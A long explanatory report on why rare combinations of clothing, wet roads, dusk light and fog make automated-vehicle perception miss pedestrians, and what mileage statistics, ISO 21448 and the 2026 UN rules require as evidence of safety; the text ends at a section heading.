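# Edge cases in autonomous driving validation: how rare combinations of object properties, weather and light defeat perception

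## Edge cases, surfaces and the chain from sensor to driving decision

Validating an automated vehicle means gathering enough evidence that it will drive safely on public roads. Much of the difficulty comes from edge cases, which are situations that a driving system rarely encounters and may handle wrongly. Some would surprise anyone, while others are awkward combinations of ordinary things.

A pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb at dusk, just after rain. A car 40 metres away is travelling at 50 km/h, so it will reach the crossing point in about 2.9 seconds. The pedestrian is 4 metres to the right of the car's path and walking at 1.4 metres per second, so both will reach that point at about the same time. Within that time, a driving system has to detect the pedestrian from light and radio echoes and apply the brakes. Engineers usually divide this work into sensing, detection, tracking,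 prediction and planning.

### From the street to the brakes

Sensing comes first, and most automated vehicles use more than one kind of sensor. A camera focuses light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, and each cell records the brightness at its point, usually through a red, green or blue filter. The resulting picture has fine detail and colour but no direct measurement of distance.

Lidar fires short pulses of laser light, usually in the invisible near-infrared, and times the echoes. Distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from the coat at 40 metres arrives after about 267 billionths of a second. Many such measurements form a point cloud, a set of positions in space, each recorded with the strength of its echo.

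Radar does something similar with radio waves. Car radars typically operate near 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres. Radar measures distance and direction, and gets the closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect). The strength of the echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how large the object appears to radar, which can differ from its physical size.

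The perception software still has to identify the pedestrian in these outputs. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) describes perception as two steps, in which sensors produce data and algorithms then interpret the data as instances of concepts. "Pedestrian" is one such concept and covers any person in the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle, with attributes such as pose, size, motion and activity. The detector, a trained model, does most of this interpretation and outputs a list of objects, each with a class, a position, a size and a confidence score. For the dusk scene, the list might include a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right, with a confidence of 0.62. Developers usually set a threshold for the score, and entries below it are removed from the list.

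Tracking matches each new detection with earlier ones. It outputs an object with a lasting identity and a velocity, here a pedestrian moving left at 1.4 metres per second. Prediction turns the track into possible futures, perhaps an 80% chance that the pedestrian keeps walking and a 20% chance that they stop at the kerb. The planner compares candidate paths for the car against those futures and sends the chosen path, with a position and speed for each moment, to the controller that works the brakes and steering.

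In this design, each stage works from the output of the stage before it. If the detector's list contains no pedestrian, the tracker has nothing to follow, and the planner may compute a path straight through where the pedestrian is walking. Some developers now train a single "end-to-end" network that goes from sensor data to a driving path. Such a network still has to solve the same problems, but the intermediate lists may not exist in a form that anyone can inspect.

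### Who watches the road, and where the system may drive

The consequences of a missed detection depend partly on whether a human is responsible for watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, a feature steers, controls speed or does both, while the driver supervises and steps in when needed. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the entire driving task on a sustained basis. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over, so that person must be ready to respond but does not have to watch the road in the meantime. The levels apply to features, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for ordinary roads and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams.

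Level 2 systems are the common case. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that manufacturers have already put them into millions of vehicles and that they require the driver to stay fully engaged at all times. Automatic emergency braking falls outside SAE's levels of automation because it acts only for a moment, but it still belongs with driver assistance because the driver remains responsible for watching and intervening.

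With driver assistance, a driver who notices the dark coat should brake whatever the detector reports. An automated driving system has no driver to catch what the detector misses, so it must be more reliable. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020) that a system which rescues a driver from a mistake nine times out of ten is still a gain, provided it does not cause a crash the tenth time. For a system that does all the driving, a 90% success rate is far too low.

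Both kinds of system have an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. These conditions can include weather, time of day, geography, road type and speed. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Conditions can also change during a trip. In another SAE example, a Level 3 highway feature needs clearly visible lane lines. It handles a short faded stretch by using a map or following the vehicle ahead, but when the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

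An operational design domain limits the conditions in which an automated car may drive, but it does not usually list what pedestrians may wear. A system whose domain includes city streets, dusk and light rain therefore has to handle a pedestrian in a dark coat under all three conditions at once, even if nobody tested that combination.

### What counts as an edge case

The literature has no agreed definition of an edge case. Kalisvaart (2021), in *Introducing edge cases*, explains that in software engineering a single parameter triggers the problem in an edge case, while a corner case needs several at once. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, instead define a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. They define an edge case as a rare situation that needs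 specific design attention before the system can handle it safely. The icy-road combination becomes an edge case only if the conditions together produce some new effect on the system's behaviour. By this definition, a rare situation that the system handles without special work is not an edge case.

An edge case is therefore relative to a particular system at a particular time, and stops being one once engineers have found it and dealt with it. It also follows that human surprise is a poor guide to edge cases. Koopman, Kane and Black include situations that are "unremarkable (to a human)" and not even unusual combinations, such as a light haze that makes perception fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a real early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction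 zones, conditions in which people wear yellow so that drivers will notice them.

This mismatch matters for regulation. A UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), such a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and competent drivers cope with haze. One of the legal texts is still a draft. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

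Koopman defines edge cases more broadly in his newer essay than in the 2019 paper. He includes anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find it rare, and holds that any mistake without an equipment fault shows that the system has met an edge case. Industry usage is narrower. Tech Brew reported in February 2026 that trouble with school buses often does not count as an edge case, because school buses are common, though Koopman would count it. He is right that "edge case" can become an excuse, but his definition seems too broad for planning tests. If every mistake is an edge case by definition, the term doesn't help testers decide where to look. A detector can presumably also fail on things its training data covered well.

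From here on, an edge case is a rare situation that a driving system may handle wrongly, even if a human finds it ordinary. Its conditions may each be fairly common, as long as the combination is rare. For example, if one pedestrian image in twenty shows dark clothing, one in twenty a wet road and one in twenty dusk, and the three are independent, only one image in 8,000 shows all of them. Rarity is also separate from danger. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) treats "typical", "critical" and "edge" as overlapping labels, since both a typical scenario and an edge case can carry a safety risk. "Corner case" will appear only where a source uses it, often with much the same meaning.

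Testers ask for more combinations. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) surveyed people who test automated driving systems, and about 59% of follow-up responses mentioned a lack of diverse corner cases. One respondent wanted a scenario in which a vehicle travelling at high speed in heavy fog at night suddenly meets a black animal crossing the road.

### The levels in the corner-case literature

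Perception researchers often sort corner cases by what is unusual about them. The best-known scheme has five levels, and *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with scenes concrete enough to stage for a camera.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples from Breitenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image values, across the whole picture or in a small part | The setting sun blinds the camera after a turn to the west; a leaf lands on the windshield |
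| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | A busy street in rain and darkness; a city after heavy snow |
| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street; a person with a walking frame |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A fallen tree on the street; a demonstration |
| Scenario | A sequence of events over time | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

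The levels run from cases that are in theory easier for software to recognise as unusual to harder ones, regardless of how dangerous they are. Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, extended the scheme from cameras to lidar and radar. Their version, as *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) reproduces it, also separates hardware faults such as a dead pixel from physical effects such as overexposure. A low sun belongs with the physical effects because the camera still works as built, so the problem falls under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise although nothing has broken. The levels are still in use, for example as the starting point for *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a test set for driving planners.

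The dusk pedestrian does not fit in any one row. Rain and darkness belong to the domain level, headlight glare off the wet road can belong to the pixel level, and a person in a dark coat is hardly an unusual object.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to defining corner cases by example. Their strongest example is the traffic jam, which the example-based literature lists as an anomaly even though the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler worked only in traffic jams. They propose that a corner case is a sensor reading *x* with a correct label *y* for which P(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. A "semantic" case brings an unfamiliar object into a familiar-looking scene, and a "covariate" case changes the look of the whole scene while the objects stay familiar. To study both at once,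 they added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of road-obstacle images. Their definition suits combinations better than the levels do, because the joint probability can be close to zero even when each condition is common by itself. To apply it, however, a tester has to know what the training data contained.

### What a surface sends back

Every sensor in the car depends on energy that surfaces reflect. Reflectance is the fraction of the arriving energy that a surface returns. The directions of the returned energy matter as much as the amount.

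A diffuse surface scatters energy over a wide range of directions. Matt cloth, dry asphalt and unglazed brick behave roughly this way, so they look about equally bright from any side. When a lidar pulse strikes a matt cloth coat, only a tiny part of it returns to the car, because the rest of the reflected light spreads out over the street.

A specular surface, such as still water, glass or polished metal, reflects energy like a mirror, at the same angle at which it arrived. Dry asphalt scatters headlight beams in all directions, including back to the driver, but a film of rainwater reflects much of the light onward, away from the car. The film also produces bright mirror images of street lamps and oncoming headlights. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew an extreme example of something hard to perceive: a person carrying a disco ball, whose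 small mirrors face in many directions.

Retroreflective materials return energy towards its source from a wide range of angles. Road signs, number plates and the strips on safety vests use glass beads or tiny three-sided corners to do this. A driver sits close to the headlights, so a sign that looks dull by day looks bright to the driver at night. A lidar's laser and receiver are side by side, so the same sign returns a very strong signal.

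Most real objects mix these behaviours. Car paint, for instance, has a diffuse coloured layer under a glossy clear coat. The mix also depends on wavelength, because a surface acts as a mirror when its bumps are small compared with the wavelength. A common rule of thumb for head-on waves puts the limit on bump height at one eighth of the wavelength, which is about 0.5 millimetres for a 77-gigahertz radar and about 0.1 micrometres for a 905-nanometre lidar. A painted wall with a fine grain can therefore be diffuse to the lidar and specular to the radar.

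The amount of energy that comes back also depends on wavelength, so the coat's colour does not determine how it will appear to a lidar. Human eyes respond to light between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres, and colour summarises reflectance within that band, but car lidars commonly work at 905 or 1,550 nanometres. Green leaves reflect perhaps a tenth of visible light and around half of the near-infrared just beyond it. Many black dyes absorb visible light but let the fibres underneath reflect strongly in the near-infrared, whereas carbon black, a common pigment, absorbs in both bands. Two coats that look identical can therefore return very different amounts of laser light.

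*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that the usual layered models for describing traffic scenarios record the environment objectively but do not explicitly cover properties that matter to machine perception, such as surface materials that affect radar reflections. A tester can therefore specify the pedestrian, the rain and the time of day without specifying how the pedestrian's coat reflects radar.

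## Why situations that seldom occur need so much testing

Even if a tester records how a pedestrian's coat reflects light and radar, they still have to encounter the coat, a wet road and dusk together often enough to learn how the car handles the combination. The simplest approach is to drive and wait for those encounters, and a short calculation gives the distance required.

### The arithmetic of miles without a crash

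If a serious event happens at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or about e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce *n* event-free miles less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest rate not ruled out is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 miles without an event, the 95% upper bound is about 3 events per 1,000 miles.

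Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this to deaths. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quoted the original RAND Corporation report's illustration that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

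Driving that distance shows only that the cars are no worse than the benchmark. A single fatal crash raises the distance required to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound for one event is roughly 4.7/*n*. Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes far more driving, which RAND estimated at 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause roughly 55 deaths and the safer cars roughly 44. Chance moves a count of 44 by about 6.6 in either direction, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough for 95% confidence.

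*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters for a new fleet with one or two fatal crashes, but at 44 deaths the normal curve is a fair approximation, and the 275-million figure does not use it. The assumption of a constant rate is a more serious weakness. Developers change the software and enter new cities while the miles accumulate, so old miles may be poor evidence of how the current car performs.

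### What 271 million driverless miles show

A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has driven about as far as RAND's example. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered about 271 million miles with no human driver. About 92 million of those were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Quartz (2026) put the total through March at over 220 million, so the fleet drove up to 50 million miles from April through June.

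Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. These figures imply about 3 serious crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. Even allowing for luck in so small a count, the reduction would still be about 87%, if the human benchmark is right. In a September update, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 crashes with injuries and reduced injury crashes involving pedestrians by 93%.

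This is good evidence that the fleet as a whole injures fewer people on the streets where it drives. It does not settle the question about deaths, even though 271 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million. RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths in those miles, and its benchmark covers every kind of US road. Waymo uses benchmarks for surface streets, and Quartz notes that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

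A fleet total is also weak evidence about any particular condition. If one mile in 100,000 includes a dark-clothed pedestrian on a wet road at dusk, Waymo's record would contain about 2,700 such miles. Even if the cars were 100 times as dangerous in those miles as an average human driver is overall, the expected number of serious crashes there would be only about 0.06, so the problem would almost certainly not show up in the total. With no serious crashes in those 2,700 miles, the upper bound on the crash rate would be about one per 900 miles, which is far too high to show that the cars are safe in that condition.

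Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) notes that a fair comparison has to account for road type, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. Waymo's release notes (2025) list data files that give miles by location, individual crashes and comparisons with benchmarks. The file descriptions do not mention weather or light, so an outsider would struggle to calculate a crash rate for wet roads at dusk.

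### Dawn and dusk in the crash records

Researchers who don't know how many miles cars drove in each condition can still look for patterns in the crashes. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 California crashes of cars with an automated driving system to five crashes of human-driven cars. The matched crashes happened at the same place, or a similar one within five miles, on the same type of road and at a similar time and day of the week. The researchers then used a regression to estimate which features were more common in the automated group.

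Dawn or dusk had an odds ratio of 5.25 (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79), and turning had one of 1.99. Rain had an odds ratio of 0.34, meaning that it was less typical of the automated cars' crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that the sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light and that shadows and reflections may confuse detection, but they cannot test this explanation with their data.

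The study's abstract describes automated-vehicle crashes as 5.25 times more frequent at dawn and dusk, and IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds* repeated the claim. The study can't support it, because its data cover only crashes and not how far anyone drove at dusk. If, over equal distances, human drivers had 100 crashes in daylight and 5 at dusk, while automated cars had 20 and 5, the two groups would be equally safe at dusk. Yet the odds ratio would be (5/20) ÷ (5/100) = 5. A high ratio can mean just that automated cars are very good at avoiding daytime crashes.

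The headline result calls for caution for other reasons too. In the full dataset, which also includes Level 2 cars, dawn and dusk account for 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 4.9% of the human drivers', the opposite pattern. Matching can legitimately reverse a raw comparison, but if the 3.5% share held among the 548 cases, the result would be based on about 19 crashes. Matching on time of day should also remove much of the difference in light, so the estimate depends on the groups in which some difference remained.

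A human was also driving in some of the "automated" crashes. In the wider data, these cars were in manual mode in 72% of the crashes where they rear-ended a human-driven car. Abdel-Aty and Ding mention dropping cases with an unclear road type but do not mention dropping cases of manual driving. According to IoT World Today, critics also doubted the accuracy of the companies' own crash reports.

The result is a reason to test dawn and dusk carefully, but it is weak evidence that crash risk is higher at those times. It also does not show the effect of combined conditions, because rain and dawn or dusk enter the model as separate terms and none of its eleven significant variables represents the two together.

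### How often conditions coincide

If a low sun, a wet road and very dark clothing each occur independently in 1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians, all three coincide in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of encounters, or one in a million.

However, weather and light are seldom independent. The general rule is P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B), where the vertical bar means "given". A late-afternoon shower can leave the road wet just as the sky clears, so the road might be wet in 5% of low-sun encounters instead of 1%. The combination then occurs once in 200,000 encounters, five times as often. During the shower itself, cloud hides the sun, so the correlation is negative. In the extreme case, the three conditions always occur together, in 1% of encounters, which is 10,000 times as often as if they were independent.

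A tester who multiplies the frequencies of separate conditions can therefore badly misjudge how often they occur together. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists the dependencies between such conditions as an open challenge. It also says that estimating how likely each condition is in the real world will require new ways to use crash data, weather records and road-maintenance reports.

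A combination of conditions that the developer probably never saw in testing can occur every week after launch, because a deployed fleet drives many more miles. If the combination occurs in one of every million pedestrian encounters, and there is one encounter per mile, a test programme of 100,000 miles has about a 10% chance of meeting it even once. A fleet that drives 50 million miles in three months meets it about 50 times in that period.

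By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 of these rare encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1% of them. If one encounter in a million is of this kind, finding 300 on the road takes about 300 million encounters, whereas a tester who already knows which scene to stage needs only 300 runs.

### The heavy tail

It is hard to know what to stage when there are many dangerous situations and each is very rare. Consider two driving systems that each meet a situation they mishandle once per 100,000 miles. The first has ten weaknesses that each show up once per million miles, while the second has 100,000 weaknesses that each show up once per 10 billion miles.

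Suppose two developers each test a self-driving system for 10 million miles and record about 100 failures. The first system has ten weaknesses, and each causes about ten of the failures. Once the developer fixes them, almost none remain. The second system has 100,000 equally rare weaknesses, and the test reveals about 100 of them, once each. Fixing those lowers the failure rate by only 0.1%, and the next 10 million miles will reveal about 100 new ones. The second system has a heavy-tailed distribution of failures, meaning that very rare types together make up a large share of the total.

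*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that when hazardous situations have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown ones for safety approval may cost more than any developer can afford. This may be true even if every known hazard has a fix and all the available evidence looks good.

The failure log gives a developer some evidence of which kind of system they have. The mathematician I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, published a way to estimate the chance of seeing a new type in 1953. If *n* observations include N₁ types that appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is about N₁/*n*.

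The estimate works because any observation in the log could equally well have been the latest to arrive. It would have been new only if its type appears nowhere else in the log, and the share of such observations is N₁/*n*. In the example, the first developer has 100 failures and no type that appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. The second has about 100 types that appear once, so the estimate is close to 100%. Most real logs would fall between the two. If 2,000 reports include 60 types seen once, about 3% of future failures should be of a new type.

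*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine-learning systems in use. A condition that appears twice in the data is no longer new, but two examples are hardly enough to show that the system handles it. The paper therefore sets a threshold τ for how many observations each condition needs, and estimates how much of the system's real use involves conditions with fewer observations than that.

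The estimate depends on how people sort the log. If one engineer files every missed pedestrian under a single type while another separates them by clothing, light and road surface, the second will have far more types with one entry. The estimate also relies on future driving resembling past driving, so one based on a log from Phoenix may badly underestimate the surprises in a rainy city. The log also leaves out any pedestrian the system missed without anyone noticing the error.

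### How ISO 21448 handles the unknown

The car industry's main standard for this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). The first full edition, published in 2022, replaced a preliminary version from 2019, widened the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a part on monitoring cars after release. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor.

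Developers first specify what the function should do and under what conditions. They then list hazards, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Next they look for functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses that exist even when every part works as built. One kind is a gap in the specification, such as a failure to state how dark a coat the detector must handle. The other is a limit on performance, such as a camera that cannot capture both a bright reflection and a dark coat in one image.

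An insufficiency may do no harm until a triggering condition exposes it. In this example, the glare from the wet road is a triggering condition for the camera. According to ISO's 2021 draft, a gap in the specification and "one or more triggering conditions" together lead to hazardous behaviour, so the standard allows for combinations of conditions. Engineers decide whether a particular analysis includes them.

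The standard then sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian in a pale coat at noon, for whom the car brakes in tests | Area 2: the dark coat on a wet road at dusk, after testers have seen the car miss it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a scene nobody has tried, which the car would handle | Area 3: the dark coat on a wet road at dusk, before anyone has tried it |

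The work is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. When a test reveals the problem with the dark coat, that scene moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Engineers can then improve the system, restrict where it operates or have it hand control to a person. If new tests show that the fix works, the scene moves to Area 1.

Neither hazardous area will ever be empty, so developers need an acceptance criterion for the risk that remains. One example in ISO's 2021 draft is an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics. Another compares an unwanted steering correction with a gust of side wind, which drivers already know how to handle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual principles behind such criteria. A new system might have to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, prevent more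 harm than it causes, or carry a risk as low as reasonably practicable.

Developers then break the overall criterion down into validation targets for classes of scenarios. Suppose that the dark-coat scene may cause at most one injury per billion miles. If the scene occurs once per million miles and one failure in ten injures someone, the car may fail in at most 1% of such scenes. Showing this takes 300 runs without a failure. If the conditions are correlated, so that the scene occurs five times as often, the permitted failure rate drops to 0.2% and the tester needs 1,500 runs. A tester who underestimates how often sun and rain coincide will therefore do too few runs.

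The standard also applies to driver assistance. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Under ISO 26262, the feature needed only ordinary quality management, partly because the driver remains responsible. But their SOTIF analysis found a hazard: if the perception system misclassifies a road as within the feature's operational design domain, the feature may signal that the driver can let go of the wheel where manual steering is necessary. They rated the possible injuries as severe and concluded that the developer must assess the remaining risk.

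### Can anyone measure what nobody has seen?

Area 3 is the weak point of this scheme. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criterion "with sufficient confidence", as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes it. But nobody can list the scenarios in Area 3, since listing one makes it known. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. If the heavy-tail argument is right, a developer could apply such methods diligently and still leave most of Area 3 undiscovered.

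One reply is that the acceptance criterion concerns probability, which can be estimated without a list of the unseen types. The Good-Turing estimate gives the combined probability of all unseen types. Their number is harder to estimate. The statistician Anne Chao's formula, N₁²/(2N₂), gives only a minimum, where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If 60 types have been seen once and 20 twice, at least 90 more probably remain unseen. The true number could be much higher, but a developer can accept not knowing it if the combined probability of the unseen types is low enough.

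This reply is correct, but it does not reduce the mileage needed to show that a system is safe. If a log of *n* miles contains no surprises, the combined rate of all unseen types could still be as high as 3/*n*. Ruling out unknown hazards down to one event per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles, just as it does for deaths. Good-Turing can, however, show fairly early that a system has a heavy tail.

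Engineers can also look for unknown scenarios by reasoning instead of waiting to encounter them. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) proposes this for cases where driven kilometres and simulations are not enough. An engineer who knows that a camera struggles with glare can ask what causes glare and identify a wet road at dusk as a risk without having driven on one. The paper demonstrates the method with collision avoidance on a mobile robot but leaves quantifying the remaining risk to future work. Reasoning from known weaknesses will also miss weaknesses that nobody suspects, such as an early perception system's trouble with yellow clothing.

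*Positive Trust Balance* accepts that some unknowns will remain at release and puts more weight on field monitoring afterwards, which it treats as essential alongside improvement during development. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 devotes a full clause to field monitoring. If monitoring uncovers a new triggering condition, the developer has to reconsider the risk evaluation. A large fleet meets one-in-a-million combinations every week, so monitoring can find things that no affordable test programme would, but members of the public are present when it does.

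Together, these replies mean a developer can show that new types of failure have become infrequent, that a search based on the sensors' weaknesses no longer finds any, and that a process exists to catch those that remain. This is a weaker claim than "the unknown risk is acceptable", and regulators have to decide whether it is enough.

### What the new UN rules require

The UN's rules leave much of that decision open to argument. The vehicle-standards forum approved them in June, and they are due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Only UN Regulation No. 185 is still open to objections, until 30 January. A parallel global technical regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country implements it through its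 own rule-making.

Neither text sets a number of miles or a fixed examination. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative described the drafts in March as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

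Regulation No. 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires manufacturers to explain how they identify and generate scenarios, which must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures. Manufacturers must also give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they use to judge whether their tests reasonably cover the operational design domain and its boundaries. Assessors then check whether the combined results from simulation, test tracks and real roads are sufficient.

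Foretellix, which sells software for measuring such coverage, exaggerates when it says that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, because real-road testing is one of the three sources that assessors must consider. The quoted paragraphs do rule out a safety case that consists only of a mileage total.

"Reasonable" coverage still needs interpretation. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they choose and how many. It also removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This makes the guidance easier to apply to very different vehicles, but it drops the kind of calculation that would show that a sample of 30 runs is too small. The wider guidance document was still in draft over the summer, and further changes were expected for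 a September session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The quoted paragraphs do not specify which conditions a manufacturer must test together, so a company could test wet roads, dusk and dark clothing separately and argue that it has covered all three. Other proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors challenge this by varying the manufacturer's scenarios, including the assumptions about the environment, to check whether the evidence is representative. If the car passed a wet-road test at noon, for example, an assessor could ask for the test to be repeated at dusk with the pedestrian in a dark coat.

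## How size, contrast and light make a camera miss an object

When an assessor repeats a wet-road test at dusk with the pedestrian in a dark coat, much less light from the pedestrian reaches the car's camera. Light from the sky, street lamps and headlights reflects off the coat, travels through the air, windscreen and lens, and falls on a sensor. Software then turns the sensor's readings into a picture for the detector. The pedestrian can disappear from the image at any of these steps, and later steps usually can't recover what an earlier one lost.

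### Contrast against the background

An object shows up in an image only if its brightness or colour differs from whatever lies behind it. Engineers measure brightness as luminance, the light that a surface sends in the camera's direction, in candelas per square metre. Contrast is the difference between the two luminances divided by that of the background:

C = (L_object − L_background) / L_background

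An object can be nearly invisible when its brightness is close to that of its background. If the same light falls on two matt surfaces, the contrast between them depends only on their reflectances, however strong the light is. A coat that reflects 5% of the light has a contrast of −0.5 against dry asphalt that reflects 10%. Water darkens asphalt, and if the wet road scatters only 5.5% back, the contrast shrinks to about −0.09. Pale objects have the same problem against a bright background. A white panel at 8,200 candelas per square metre has a contrast of 0.025 against a sky at 8,000.

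The background behind an object in a camera image depends on the object's height. On a flat road, the horizon appears at the camera's height, so a camera 1.4 metres up shows a pedestrian's legs and chest against the road and their head against sky or buildings. A box lying in the lane has only road behind it, while most of a tall trailer appears against the sky.

Reflections on a wet road also change the background. If an oncoming car's headlamp is 0.7 metres high and 60 metres away, its reflection appears on the road 40 metres from the camera, as far away as the pedestrian in the dusk scene. Rough asphalt stretches the reflection into a long streak. A streak behind the pedestrian can help the camera, because the coat becomes a dark silhouette. But as the road behind the coat goes from darker than the coat to much brighter, the contrast passes through zero. A tester who tries only a dull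 wet road and a brightly shining one could miss the point in between where the road is as bright as the coat.

Reflections can also hide parts of a scene. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) simulates reflections of the sun, street lamps and vehicles, and notes that sunlight reflecting off a road after rain can hide lane markings completely. Other reflections look like objects. *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024) measured their effect by running detectors on images of water before and after painting over the reflections. Calm water reflects more clearly than asphalt, so the results may not apply to roads, but the same method would work there.

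### How many pixels an object covers

An object's width in the image is

w = f × s / d

where *s* is its real width, *d* its distance and *f* the focal length measured in pixels. A 6-millimetre lens over pixels 3 micrometres apart has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. An object 0.2 metres wide at 100 metres then spans 2,000 × 0.2 / 100 = 4 pixels. COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs for training and testing detectors, classes anything smaller than 32 by 32 pixels as small. The object reaches 32 pixels only at 12.5 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.9 seconds.

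Developers often shrink images to save computing time, and halving the image width reduces an object 4 pixels wide to 2. Once an object is narrower than a pixel, it also loses contrast, because the pixel averages it with the background. A bar 2 centimetres thick spans 0.4 pixels at 100 metres, so a contrast of −0.5 becomes −0.2 at best.

### Fog

Fog scatters light out of the line of sight and adds scattered light of its own. The contrast that remains at distance *d* is

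C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and β, the extinction coefficient, describes how quickly the fog removes light. With β = 0.03 per metre, e^(−1.5) or about 22% of the contrast is left at 50 metres. At 100 metres only 5% is left, the level that meteorologists commonly use to define visibility.

The formula assumes a background as bright as the fog, such as the sky at the horizon. Contrast falls further against a dark road. Suppose the road has a luminance of 5, the coat 2.5 and the fog 100. Through 50 metres of fog, the road appears at 78.8 and the coat at 78.2, so the contrast is less than 1%, whereas the formula would give 11%. At night, light from the car's headlights has to cross the fog twice, so the camera receives only about 5% of the light that would return from 50 metres in clear air.

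### The windscreen and the lens

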